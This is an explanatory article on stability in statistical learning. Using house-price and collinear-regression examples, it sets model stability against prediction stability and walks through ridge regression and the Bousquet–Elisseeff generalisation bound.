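# Model stability and prediction stability, and what each means for generalisation bounds

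## What can change when the training data change

The stability of a statistical or machine learning method is the degree to which its results stay the same when the data change a little. People find it hard to trust a model whose description of the world changes with every new batch of data. Stability also helps explain why a method that does well on past cases also does well on new ones. Rogers, Devroye and Wagner proved the first results of this kind in the 1970s, and *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) gave definitions that researchers still use.

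A method's predictions can be stable even when its model is not. A well-known example is the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions). Refitting a forest on slightly different data may give the individual trees quite different questions but hardly change the averaged prediction for a given case.

### Fitting a model and judging it

Suppose five houses recently sold in one town for €200,000, €220,000, €240,000, €260,000 and €280,000, and someone recorded the address, floor area and price of each. This list is a training sample, a set of examples that each pair an input (here, the address and floor area) with an outcome (the price). A learning algorithm takes a training sample and returns a rule, called the fitted model, for predicting outcomes from inputs. One very crude algorithm averages the prices and returns a model that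 predicts that average for every house. For these five sales, the model predicts €240,000.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. Here it can be the distance in euros between prediction and price, so the loss on the most expensive house is €40,000. The training error is the average loss over the five houses in the sample, which is €24,000. The true error is the expected loss on a new house from the same market. Nobody can calculate it, because it depends on sales that have not happened yet, but suppose it were €27,000. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, here €3,000. The gap is usually positive, because the algorithm has fitted the model to the same examples that produce the training error.

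The same five houses can also give a less optimistic estimate of the model's error. We leave one house out, fit the model on the other four, and measure how far its prediction is from the price of the house left out. Without the €280,000 house, the average falls to €230,000, so the prediction is off by €50,000. Repeating this for each house and averaging the errors gives the leave-one-out error, here €30,000.

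A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about the gap. It typically has this form: if the n training examples come independently from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + ε.

The user chooses δ, the tolerated chance of an unlucky sample. The margin ε depends on n, on δ and on a property of the learning algorithm that the theorem assumes. Some bounds use the leave-one-out error instead of the training error. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, so it would not apply to house prices after a crash. It can also be true but too loose to rule anything out, as when the margin is €600,000 and no loss could exceed €500,000.

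Much of learning theory considers every model that an algorithm might have returned and bounds the largest gap between training error and true error among them, which gets harder as the collection of possible models grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead bound the gap for the one model that the algorithm does return, assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning not too sensitive to its data. The bound doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. An algorithm that ignores the data and always predicts €100,000 is as stable as an algorithm can be, so its training error and true error will be close together, but both will be large.

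### From structure to average error

Refit a model on altered data and there are at least five things to compare between the old fit and the new one:

- the structure, meaning which variables the model uses or which questions a tree asks and in what order
- the parameters, meaning the numbers inside the model, such as coefficients or the thresholds in a tree
- the predictions at given inputs
- the loss at a given example
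- the average error over all new examples

Model stability concerns structure and parameters. Prediction stability, loss stability and error stability concern the other three items, in that order.

Two models with the same structure and the same parameters are the same function, so they give equal predictions everywhere. Nearly equal parameters may not give nearly equal predictions. In a linear model, a tiny change in a coefficient makes a proportionally tiny change in the prediction. In a tree, moving a threshold from 100 to 101 square metres does not affect the predictions for most houses, but it sends every house between the two sizes down another branch, where the prediction may be very different.

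Close predictions give close losses if the loss is Lipschitz. A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if changing the prediction by some amount never changes the loss by more than L times that amount. The distance in euros between the predicted and true price has L = 1. The squared distance has no single constant in general, but if all prices and predictions lie between 0 and M, then L = 2M works. A loss that counts a wrong yes-or-no answer as 1 and a right one as 0 is not Lipschitz as a function of the underlying score, because a change in the score from 0.499 to 0.501 can flip the answer. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) uses the Lipschitz condition to turn its results about predictions into results about losses. (The paper gives the new tolerance as ε/L, but it should be Lε.) Close losses then give close average errors, because the difference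 between two averages is never larger than the average of the absolute differences.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Two models can have close average errors but very different losses on individual houses, if one does well in the north of the town and badly in the south while the other does the opposite. Equal losses do not imply equal predictions, since predictions of €230,000 and €250,000 are equally wrong for a €240,000 house. Equal predictions do not imply equal structure, since a tree that splits on size and then on location can give the same predictions as one that splits on location first.

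Models that differ in form often make the same predictions, as in that last example. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, listed all the small trees that come close to the best achievable score on a data set about reoffending. They found about 12,800 trees on average, which amounted to only about 2,100 different prediction rules. The opposite case, in which equally accurate models make different predictions, has more serious consequences. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 neural networks for each of several medical imaging tasks. Almost all the networks for a given task were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet the share of images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one combination of task and network design to 50% for another.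 Only the random starting values of the last layer varied between training runs, and the data stayed the same, so the experiment shows that equally accurate networks can make different predictions but not how much a change of data would matter.

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) explain in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* that when many different models fit almost equally well, a slight change in the data is enough to change which one is chosen. The new model may predict about as well as the old one while looking nothing like it. This can matter to users even when accuracy does not suffer. Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, describes engineers who used decision trees to find out why a manufacturing process had low yields. Different batches of data produced radically different trees, although the engineers had good reason to think that the causes were fairly constant.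 They lost confidence in the trees even after seeing evidence of high accuracy.

Turney also noticed that whether two trees make the same predictions depends on which inputs one checks. Suppose two measurements nearly always rise and fall together, and a tree fitted to one batch uses the first measurement while a tree fitted to the next batch uses the second. The trees will agree on ordinary cases but may disagree where the measurements diverge. Turney therefore compared trees on inputs drawn evenly from all possible combinations of measurements, including those that rarely occur. Most generalisation theory instead assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training sample, and on such inputs the two trees make nearly the same predictions.

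Bousquet and Elisseeff begin with four definitions of stability, all of which concern the loss, either at single examples or on average. None involves splits, coefficients or any other part of the model's structure. Terminology varies across this literature. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) uses "loss stability" for a property of the average error, which this report calls error stability.

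### How much of the data changes

A definition of stability must also specify how the data change. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, give a very general definition. They generate pairs of data sets, an original and an altered copy, by some chosen method, run the algorithm on both, and take the average squared difference between the outputs. The alteration could be a deleted record or a batch of corrupted ones. For time series, where neighbouring observations depend on one another, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Leave a Window Out*, delete a block of consecutive observations.

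The two changes that matter most for what follows are removing a single training point and replacing it with a fresh one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so if additions and removals both have small effects, replacements do too. The reverse can fail. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that always predicts the size of its training sample. Replacing a point never changes its prediction, but every deletion changes it by one.

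Sample-to-sample variation is the difference between models fitted to two samples drawn independently from the same source. This is the variation that worried Turney's engineers. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) measure it as the expected squared difference between the two models' predictions. They show that it can be small even for neural networks whose parameters have nothing in common, provided both networks come close to the lowest error possible for their size and networks twice as large would do little better.

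Deleting one training example can change a prediction far less than drawing a new sample does. If the averaging algorithm is trained on 1,000 houses whose prices have the same spread as the original five, deleting one house moves the prediction by about €24 on average. Two independent samples of 1,000 houses give predictions that differ by about €1,000. Replacing the houses one at a time turns one sample into the other, and each replacement moves the average by about €32. If every replacement moved it in the same direction, the total change would be about €32,000, but most of the changes cancel out.

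How much the one-point effects cancel depends on the algorithm. The 2023 paper on coverage simulated fits on 500 examples and compared the effect of up to 25 extra training points with the sum of the one-point effects. For nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases, the sum was only slightly larger than the actual effect. For ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), single decision trees and random forests, it was far larger. So a small deletion sensitivity does not by itself mean that two research teams with separate samples will get similar predictions.

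Bousquet and Elisseeff work with one-point changes because they wanted a condition that is easy to check for a given algorithm. Proving that an algorithm meets the condition requires reasoning from how the algorithm works. Refitting a model 1,000 times with a different house missing each time only describes one sample, and Barber and Samworth point to results showing that limited data cannot certify stability in general.

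### New inputs and deleted points

Deleting a training point can change a model's predictions at new inputs and at the deleted point's own input. Let $f$ be the model fitted on the whole sample and $f_{-i}$ the model fitted without point $i$. Out-of-sample stability means that $|f(x) - f_{-i}(x)|$ is small at a new input $x$, which was not used to fit either model. In-sample stability means that $|f(x_i) - f_{-i}(x_i)|$ is small at the deleted point's input, which was used to fit only $f$. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) defines both conditions and warns that they look alike but are extremely different in practice.

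The five houses show why. Suppose an algorithm looks up each house by its address. The model returns the recorded price if the house is in the training sample and the sample average otherwise. Before any deletion, it predicts €240,000 for a new house. The table shows what happens, in thousands of euros, when each house in turn is deleted.

| Deleted house | Prediction at that house, before and after | Change there | Change at a new house |
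|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200, then 250 | 50 | 10 |
| 220 | 220, then 245 | 25 | 5 |
| 240 | 240, then 240 | 0 | 0 |
| 260 | 260, then 235 | 25 | 5 |
| 280 | 280, then 230 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | | 30 | 6 |

With so few houses, the changes in neither column are small. But the average change at a new house is 1/n of the change at the deleted house, which is one fifth here. With 1,000 houses of the same spread, the average change at a new house would be about €24, while the change at the deleted house would still be about €24,000. The look-up algorithm then passes the out-of-sample test easily and fails the in-sample test about as badly as possible. The plain averaging algorithm passes both because it treats the houses in its sample like any others, so deleting one moves the prediction by the same small amount everywhere.

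The look-up algorithm's training error is exactly zero because the model stores the price of every training house, but its true error is €27,000, the same as for plain averaging. The leave-one-out error is a much better estimate, at €30,000 for both algorithms, because leaving a house out forces the look-up model to predict the average. The 2023 paper on coverage makes the general point that if predictions at training points barely depended on whether the point was in the sample, training errors would be a good guide to future errors, and there would be far less need for leave-one-out methods. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that an algorithm that overfits substantially, fitting the accidents of its own sample, cannot meet this in-sample condition.

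Soloff and colleagues study a condition under which, for any data set and any input, deleting a randomly chosen point rarely changes the prediction much. They stress that this condition does not guarantee in-sample stability. If the €280,000 house is in a sample of 1,000, deleting any of the other 999 houses leaves the look-up prediction for it unchanged, so a randomly chosen deletion almost never matters. In-sample stability concerns the one deletion that does matter, that of the €280,000 house itself. Uniform stability, the strictest of Bousquet and Elisseeff's conditions, covers that deletion too, because it allows no exceptions for any sample, deleted point or example.

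The 2023 paper on coverage uses "in-sample" only for a training point that remains in both samples, where the look-up prediction does not change. Here, the term always refers to the deleted point.

For any learning method, we therefore need to know whether the learned model's structure or parameters can change greatly while its predictions stay stable. We also need to know whether that stability is enough for a generalisation bound, or whether the bound also requires stable predictions at the training points.

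## Linear regression with two nearly identical inputs

In linear regression, we can fully work out Turney's case of two measurements that nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose two surveyors each measure the floor area of every house sold in a town, their measurements nearly always agree, and a linear model predicts the price from both. Statisticians call such inputs collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of the others.

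To put numbers on this, express each measurement in standard deviations above or below the town's average, so that both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. Measure the price from its average too, in units that make the following true:

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the inputs and has variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. Least squares looks at n = 100 sales and picks the coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between prices and predictions.

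### The sum and the difference of the coefficients

The calculation is easiest with the sum of the two measurements, $s = x_1 + x_2$, and their difference, $t = x_1 - x_2$. Any prediction from the original inputs is also a prediction from these two:

$$b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 = A s + B t, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + b_2), \quad B = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 - b_2).$$

The sum $s$ has variance 2 + 2 × 0.99 = 3.98, the difference $t$ has variance 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated. With uncorrelated inputs and a large sample, the variance of a least squares coefficient is the noise variance divided by the product of n and the variance of its input. So A has variance 1/(100 × 3.98), about 0.0025, and B has variance 1/(100 × 0.02) = 0.5. B has the larger variance because estimating how the price changes with $t$ requires houses on which the surveyors disagree, and they typically disagree by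 only 0.14.

Since $b_1 = A + B$ and $b_2 = A - B$, each coefficient has variance 0.5025 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Their sum, 2A, has a standard deviation of 0.10, while their difference, 2B, has a standard deviation of 1.41. So 100 sales are enough to estimate the sum of the coefficients precisely, but not the difference.

A house at (1, 1), one standard deviation above average on both measurements, has $s = 2$ and $t = 0$, so its prediction is 2A, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A house at (1, −1) has $s = 0$ and $t = 2$, so its prediction is 2B, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

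If both true coefficients are 1, one sample might give estimates of 1.8 and 0.2 and another 0.4 and 1.6. Both models predict 2.0 at (1, 1). At (1, −1), the first predicts 1.6 and the second −1.2. About one sample in six will give a negative estimate for one of the two coefficients.

Penn State's online course text *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls* illustrates this geometrically. The fitted model is a plane above the two input axes, and the training inputs lie almost along a line beneath it. The plane can tilt from side to side around that line from one sample to the next, while its height along the line hardly changes.

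The table gives large-sample standard deviations for n = 100 and noise variance 1.

| Correlation of the inputs | Each coefficient | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 0.999 | 2.24 | 0.10 | 4.47 |

More data would help, but at a correlation of 0.99 it takes about 5,000 sales to estimate each coefficient as precisely as 100 sales would if the inputs were uncorrelated.

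### The average prediction and the generalisation gap

The point (1, −1) is a strange place to ask for a prediction. It requires the surveyors to disagree by 2, about 14 times their typical disagreement. For houses like those in the sample, the average variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) \times 3.98 + \mathrm{Var}(B) \times 0.02 = \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100} = 0.02.$$

The variance of $t$ cancels because a small variance makes the estimate of B uncertain but also reduces B's effect on the prediction. With d inputs, the average prediction variance is $\sigma^2 d/n$, whatever the correlations between the inputs.

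This holds in small samples too. Least squares gives the same predictions from $s$ and $t$ as from the original inputs, so we can always replace two correlated inputs with two uncorrelated ones without changing any prediction. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the exact results. The average variance of the predictions at the training inputs is $\sigma^2 d/n$, as long as no input is an exact linear function of the others. At new inputs from the same normal distribution it is $\sigma^2 d/(n - d - 1)$, or 0.0206 here, and neither formula involves the correlation.

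The generalisation gap has the same property. Take the squared difference as the loss, keep the 100 training inputs, and imagine drawing a fresh price for each of them. The fresh prices have the same mean and the same noise variance as the old ones. The only thing that sets the old prices apart is that the model has used them, so the predictions have moved towards them. Expanding the squares turns this into a formula for the expected gap:

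$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

In least squares, raising the price $y_i$ by one unit raises the prediction at $x_i$ by $h_i$, the leverage of point $i$. Leverage depends only on the inputs, lies between 0 and 1, and sums to $d$ over the sample. The covariance between $y_i$ and its prediction is $\sigma^2 h_i$, so the expected gap is $2\sigma^2 d/n$, which is 0.04 here. On average the training error is 0.98 and the error on fresh prices is 1.02, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.999, so the instability of the coefficients does not widen the gap.

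For new houses, rather than new prices for the old ones, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula gives a gap of 0.0406 if the inputs are normal and the true relationship is linear. A curved relationship adds a term that depends on how the inputs are distributed, and the variance was well above the formula's value in their simulations with heavy-tailed inputs. These gaps are averages over samples, not high-probability bounds.

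The gap here depends on the covariance in the formula, which measures how strongly a training outcome affects the prediction at its own input. This is close to what in-sample stability measures. The link is exact for least squares, because deleting point i changes the prediction there by $h_i/(1 - h_i)$ times the point's training error, $y_i - f(x_i)$. The average leverage is 0.02, so a typical deletion moves the prediction by about 2% of that error. With normally distributed inputs, the root-mean-square change is about 0.03 at the deleted house and 0.014 at a new one, whatever the correlation between the inputs. The look-up algorithm of the previous section failed the in-sample test completely, while least squares with two inputs passes both the in-sample and out-of-sample tests on average. However, its coefficients move by about 0.07 per deletion, compared with 0.01 if the inputs were uncorrelated.

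An average can hide a bad case, though. If the surveyors disagree by 1 on a single house, that house has a leverage of about a third, and its price largely determines B. If they agree almost perfectly on every other house, that house's leverage can be arbitrarily close to 1. Uniform stability must hold for such a house too, so plain least squares has no useful uniform stability constant. Adding a penalty on large coefficients gives it one, as the next section explains.

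### When new inputs differ from the old ones

Everything above assumes that the surveyors' measurements continue to agree. Suppose the second surveyor starts to include basements. This is a covariate shift, which *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and outcome unchanged. The fitted model is the same, but its predictions may now be far less stable.

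If the correlation among new houses falls from 0.99 to 0.89, the average variance of the predictions rises from 0.02 to 0.12. If it falls to 0, the average variance rises to 1.005, and the expected squared error on a new house goes from 1.02 to about 2. If the surveyors instead agree perfectly on the new houses, the variance falls from 0.02 to 0.01. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) uses linear regression to motivate the question of which shifts raise the error and which lower it. In the two-surveyor case, the error rises if the new inputs vary more than the training inputs along the direction in which the training inputs hardly varied, and falls if they vary less.

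Ecologists meet this problem whenever they fit a model in one region or climate and apply it in another. *Collinearity*, by Dormann, Elith and colleagues, gives the example of plant growth that depends only on rainfall, in a place where temperature falls as rainfall rises. A model may use temperature as a stand-in for rainfall and predict well for years. But it will wrongly predict a change in growth under a climate scenario where temperature rises and rainfall stays the same.

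In the survey's weather records, correlations between climate variables shifted by as much as 0.2 over decades, and some changed sign. Stronger correlations tended to be steadier, and one of around 0.8 fluctuated by only 0.1. But even a drop of 0.1 is enough to multiply the variance by six in the survey's example.

Dormann and colleagues also ran a large simulation that compared standard regression with methods designed for collinear data and with machine-learning methods. They trained each method on collinear inputs and, in the most extreme test, measured its predictions on inputs with no collinearity. Every method predicted worse when the collinearity changed. No algorithm can fully fix this, because the training data contain almost no information about each input's separate effect.

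### Reading the coefficients

Unstable coefficients are a problem for anyone who, like Turney's engineers, fits a model to find out what drives the outcome, even if no input ever shifts. In Penn State's example of 20 people with high blood pressure, weight and body surface area have a correlation of 0.875. When surface area is the only input, each extra square metre is associated with 34.4 mm Hg higher blood pressure. Adding weight to the model reduces this coefficient to 5.83, with a standard error (an estimate of how much it would vary between samples) of 6.06, so even its sign is in doubt.

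For a person who weighs 92 kg and has a surface area of 2 square metres, the model using weight alone predicts a blood pressure of 112.7, and the model using surface area alone predicts 114.1. The model using both predicts 112.8, with a standard error of 0.45. These predictions are so close that a doctor can use any of the three models to predict blood pressure, but the doctor would learn almost nothing from these patients about whether surface area matters apart from weight.

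Yu (2013), in *Stability*, argues that scientists should interpret only results that survive reasonable changes to the data. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, turn this into a procedure. The analyst first names a target, such as the predictions or the list of selected variables, and discards models that predict poorly. The analyst then recomputes the target under many changes to the data and the model, and interprets only what the accurate models have in common. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) advises running such checks as often as resources allow.

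In the two-surveyor example, this procedure would keep the sum of the coefficients and drop their individual values. One could then report that a house one standard deviation larger on both measurements costs about 2 units more, give or take 0.1, but not which measurement buyers respond to.

Yu's main example comes from neuroscience. The models predict activity in small cubes of brain tissue from thousands of visual features of the films a person watches. They use the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Researchers usually choose its strength by cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out data. Yu and a colleague added a stability criterion to that choice. Across 2,088 cubes, the average number of selected features fell from 58.8 to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and measured activity fell only from 0.506 to 0.499.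 More than half of the features that a scientist might have tried to explain therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

The criterion compares the fitted values of models trained on different parts of the data, so it measures prediction stability at the training inputs. For the surveyors' houses, it would indicate high stability even though the coefficients changed greatly from sample to sample. The case for the shorter lists of features rests more on simulations, in which the criterion greatly reduced the number of false features selected but also left out some true ones.

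Selecting variables makes the problem worse when inputs are collinear, because a small change in the data can swap one input for its near-copy. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* compared a range of methods for predicting a yes-or-no outcome on simulated data. The choice of method had little effect on predictive performance, but the lasso's selections became less stable as collinearity rose. The paper recommends methods with more stable selections, because readers tend to assume that excluded variables matter less than included ones.

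Stable coefficients can still mislead. Penn State describes a pharmaceutical company whose regression showed sales falling as a territory's population grew, because the model had no input for a competitor that was strong in the large territories. More data of the same kind would have made the negative coefficient more stable, but not a better estimate of how population affects sales. This is why Yu and Kumbier call stability a minimum requirement.

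## Ridge regression and the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It picks the linear model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where $\|f\|^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. With λ = 0 this would be plain least squares. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero.

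The penalty has most effect where the data determine the coefficients poorly. For the two surveyors, the data determine half the sum of the coefficients (A) well and half their difference (B) poorly. In a large sample, ridge multiplies the least squares estimate of A by 3.98/(3.98 + 2λ) and that of B by 0.02/(0.02 + 2λ). With λ = 0.1, the estimate of A keeps 95% of its value and that of B keeps 9%. The table gives standard deviations for n = 100 and a correlation of 0.99. The last column gives the model's average squared distance from the true relationship when the true coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5.

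| λ | Each coefficient | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) | Squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.022 |

With λ = 0.1, both the model and its predictions hardly change from sample to sample, even at the strange input (1, −1). But the coefficients, which average about 1.00 and 0.91, are wrong because ridge splits the effect almost equally between two nearly identical variables, whatever the true split is. Turney's engineers would get nearly the same coefficients from every batch of data, but they could not use them to work out which measurement matters.

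Kernel ridge regression extends ridge regression to curved relationships. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. The fitted model is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x)$, and the penalty uses $\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. If the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, the model is the same as linear ridge regression.

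A kernel model has one weight per training example, so deleting an example removes a weight and alters the rest. A sensible measure of the change in the model is $\|f - f_{-i}\|$, the norm of the difference between the functions fitted with and without example $i$. In the linear case this is the distance between the two lists of coefficients. Every function $g$ of this kind satisfies $|g(x)| \le \kappa\|g\|$, where κ² is the largest value that $k(x,x)$ can take, so the prediction at any input changes by at most $\kappa\|f - f_{-i}\|$.

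### Four definitions of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability through the loss. Write $\ell(f, z)$ for the loss of model $f$ on example $z$, and $R(f)$ for its true error. As before, $f_{-i}$ is the model fitted without training example $z_i$. An algorithm has stability β in one of four senses:

- Hypothesis stability: the expected change in loss at a new example, $\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f,z) - \ell(f_{-i},z)|$, is at most β.
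- Pointwise hypothesis stability: the expected change in loss at the deleted example, $\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f,z_i) - \ell(f_{-i},z_i)|$, is at most β.
- Error stability: the change in true error, $|R(f) - R(f_{-i})|$, is at most β for every sample and every deleted example.
- Uniform stability: $|\ell(f,z) - \ell(f_{-i},z)|$ is at most β for every sample, every deleted example and every example $z$.

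If two input features are always equal, an algorithm could switch between coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2) without becoming less stable under these definitions, since none of them involves parameters.

Hypothesis stability is a form of out-of-sample stability, and pointwise hypothesis stability is a form of in-sample stability. The look-up algorithm for house prices has good hypothesis stability but very poor pointwise hypothesis stability. Each definition leads to its own bounds, which suit local methods such as nearest neighbours.

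Uniform stability implies the other three. Hypothesis stability does not imply error stability as Bousquet and Elisseeff define the terms, although they say it does. Hypothesis stability is an average over samples, so it can hold even if deleting one point from a rare sample greatly changes the result, while error stability must hold for every sample. The implication holds if error stability is also averaged over samples.

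### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that an algorithm has uniform stability β, that its loss always lies between 0 and M, and that it ignores the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The same bound holds with the leave-one-out error in place of the training error and β in place of 2β.

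The proof starts with the average gap. Take a sample, and let $z'$ be a fresh example from the same source. The expected true error is the expected loss at $z'$ of the model fitted to the sample. For the expected training error, all the training examples are alike, so we can look at any one of them: it is the expected loss of a model at an example that was in its own sample. Since $z'$ and $z_i$ come from the same source, we can exchange their names, and this becomes the expected loss at $z'$ of the model fitted after $z'$ has replaced $z_i$. So

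$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f, z') - \ell(f_{i \to z'}, z')\big],$$

where $f_{i \to z'}$ is the model fitted after the replacement. The expected gap is exactly the amount by which the loss on an example falls when that example enters the sample. It is an in-sample quantity, and the equation holds for any loss and any algorithm that ignores order. The covariance formula for least squares measured the same thing for fixed inputs. Under uniform stability, a replacement changes any loss by at most 2β, so the expected gap is at most 2β too.

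For the leave-one-out error, the corresponding difference is the expected change in loss at a new example when one training example is deleted. This loss is measured out of sample, which is why the leave-one-out error worked for the look-up algorithm and the training error did not.

A gap that averages 2β can still be large on some samples, so the proof also needs to show that the gap is rarely far above its average. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of such deviations. If a quantity depends on n independent examples, and replacing one example never changes it by more than c, then the probability that it exceeds its mean by ε or more is at most $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/(nc^2))$.

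Replacing one training example changes the true error by at most 2β. It changes the loss at each of the other n − 1 training examples by at most 2β, so their contribution to the training error changes by less than 2β. The replaced example's contribution changes by at most M/n. The gap therefore changes by at most c = 4β + M/n. Putting c into McDiarmid's inequality, setting the probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the last term of the theorem.

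McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on the change for every possible sample, so the theorem assumes uniform stability rather than an averaged kind. The last term of the bound contains 4β√n, up to a factor that depends on δ, so the margin shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n only if β is of order 1/n.

### How the penalty limits β

Plain least squares has no useful β because a single house can determine B. If the surveyors disagree by 1 on one house and agree exactly on the other 99, least squares sets B to fit that one house. Ridge with λ = 0.1 moves B only about 5% as far, because the penalty adds 2λn = 20 to the sum of squared disagreements, which would otherwise be 1.

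Bousquet and Elisseeff generalise this. They assume the loss is convex and Lipschitz with constant L in the prediction. The penalty then ensures that moving a distance d from the minimum raises the objective by at least λd².

Let d be the distance $\|f - f_{-i}\|$. Since $f$ minimises the full objective, that objective is at least λd² higher at $f_{-i}$ than at $f$. Since $f_{-i}$ minimises the objective without example i, that one is at least λd² higher at $f$ than at $f_{-i}$. If we add the two inequalities, every term cancels except those for example i:

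$$2\lambda d^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\big[\ell(f_{-i},z_i) - \ell(f,z_i)\big] \le \frac{L}{n}\,|f_{-i}(x_i) - f(x_i)| \le \frac{L\kappa}{n}\,d.$$

Dividing by 2λd limits the change in the model. The change in any prediction is at most κ times that, and the change in any loss is at most L times the change in prediction:

$$\|f - f_{-i}\| \le \frac{L\kappa}{2\lambda n}, \qquad |f(x)-f_{-i}(x)| \le \frac{L\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}, \qquad \beta \le \frac{L^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

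The theorem uses only the last of these, but the proof establishes it by showing that the model itself is stable. Model stability is sufficient here but not necessary, since predictions can be stable even when the parameters are not.

The argument also works for some penalties other than a sum of squares. Bousquet and Elisseeff study a method that averages a fixed collection of rules and penalises the relative entropy between the weights and their starting values (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For this method, β is at most M²/(λn). The argument does not carry over to the lasso, whose penalty is a sum of absolute values and lacks the curvature the argument needs.

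The result assumes that the analyst fixes λ in advance. In practice people usually choose λ by cross-validation on the same data. The choice is then part of the algorithm, and deleting an example can change it.

### The bound for 10,000 examples

Suppose ridge regression is trained on 10,000 examples with λ = 0.01, κ = 1 and outcomes between 0 and 1. If predictions also stay between 0 and 1, the squared loss is at most 1 and has L = 2. Deleting one example then moves the model by at most 0.01, any prediction by at most 0.01 and any loss by at most 0.02.

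That looks very stable, and the expected gap is at most 2β = 0.04. But for δ = 0.05 the last term of the theorem is

$$(4 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.02 + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000}} = 801 \times 0.0122 \approx 9.8.$$

A true error of at most the training error plus 9.8 is no information about a loss that cannot exceed 1.

The actual gap is far smaller. The previous section's formula also applies to ridge, but the leverages sum to at most κ²/λ = 100 rather than to the number of inputs. An outcome between 0 and 1 has a noise variance of at most 0.25, so the expected gap, for fresh outcomes at the same inputs, is at most 2 × 0.25 × 100/10,000 = 0.005.

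With λ = 0.01, it would take nearly 100 million examples to bring the theorem's margin down to 0.1. With only 10,000 examples, λ would have to exceed 1.1, which shrinks the fitted values so much that the average prediction would be below 0.5 if every outcome were 1.

The margin of 9.8 is optimistic because Bousquet and Elisseeff use L = 2 for ridge, which is correct only if the predictions stay in the range of the outcomes. Ridge does not guarantee this. Their lemma limits predictions only to $\kappa/\sqrt{\lambda}$ in absolute value, which is 10 here. With predictions anywhere between −10 and 10, L is 22, the limit on β rises to 2.42 and the margin rises to about 1,200. If the loss is instead the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, L is 1 whatever the predictions, so β is at most 0.005 and the margin falls to about 2.5, which is still too large to be useful.

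Yes-or-no predictions need another adjustment. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it can only change by 0 or 1, so β must be 0 or 1. A β of 0 means the loss never depends on the training data, and a β of 1 makes the bound useless. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore work with the underlying score, whose sign gives the answer. Their loss is 1 when the score is on the wrong side of zero and falls steadily to 0 as the score reaches a chosen distance τ on the right side. If a deletion never moves the score by more than β, this loss has uniform stability β/τ. For the support vector machine, a classifier with the same squared penalty as ridge, β is at most κ²/(2λn). With the numbers above and τ = 1, the margin in the bound is again about 2.5.

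### Sharper bounds

In general, the bound for penalised methods is of order 1/(λ√n), so it is informative only if λ is much larger than 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff thought a bound of order 1/√(λn) should be possible but left it as an open problem.

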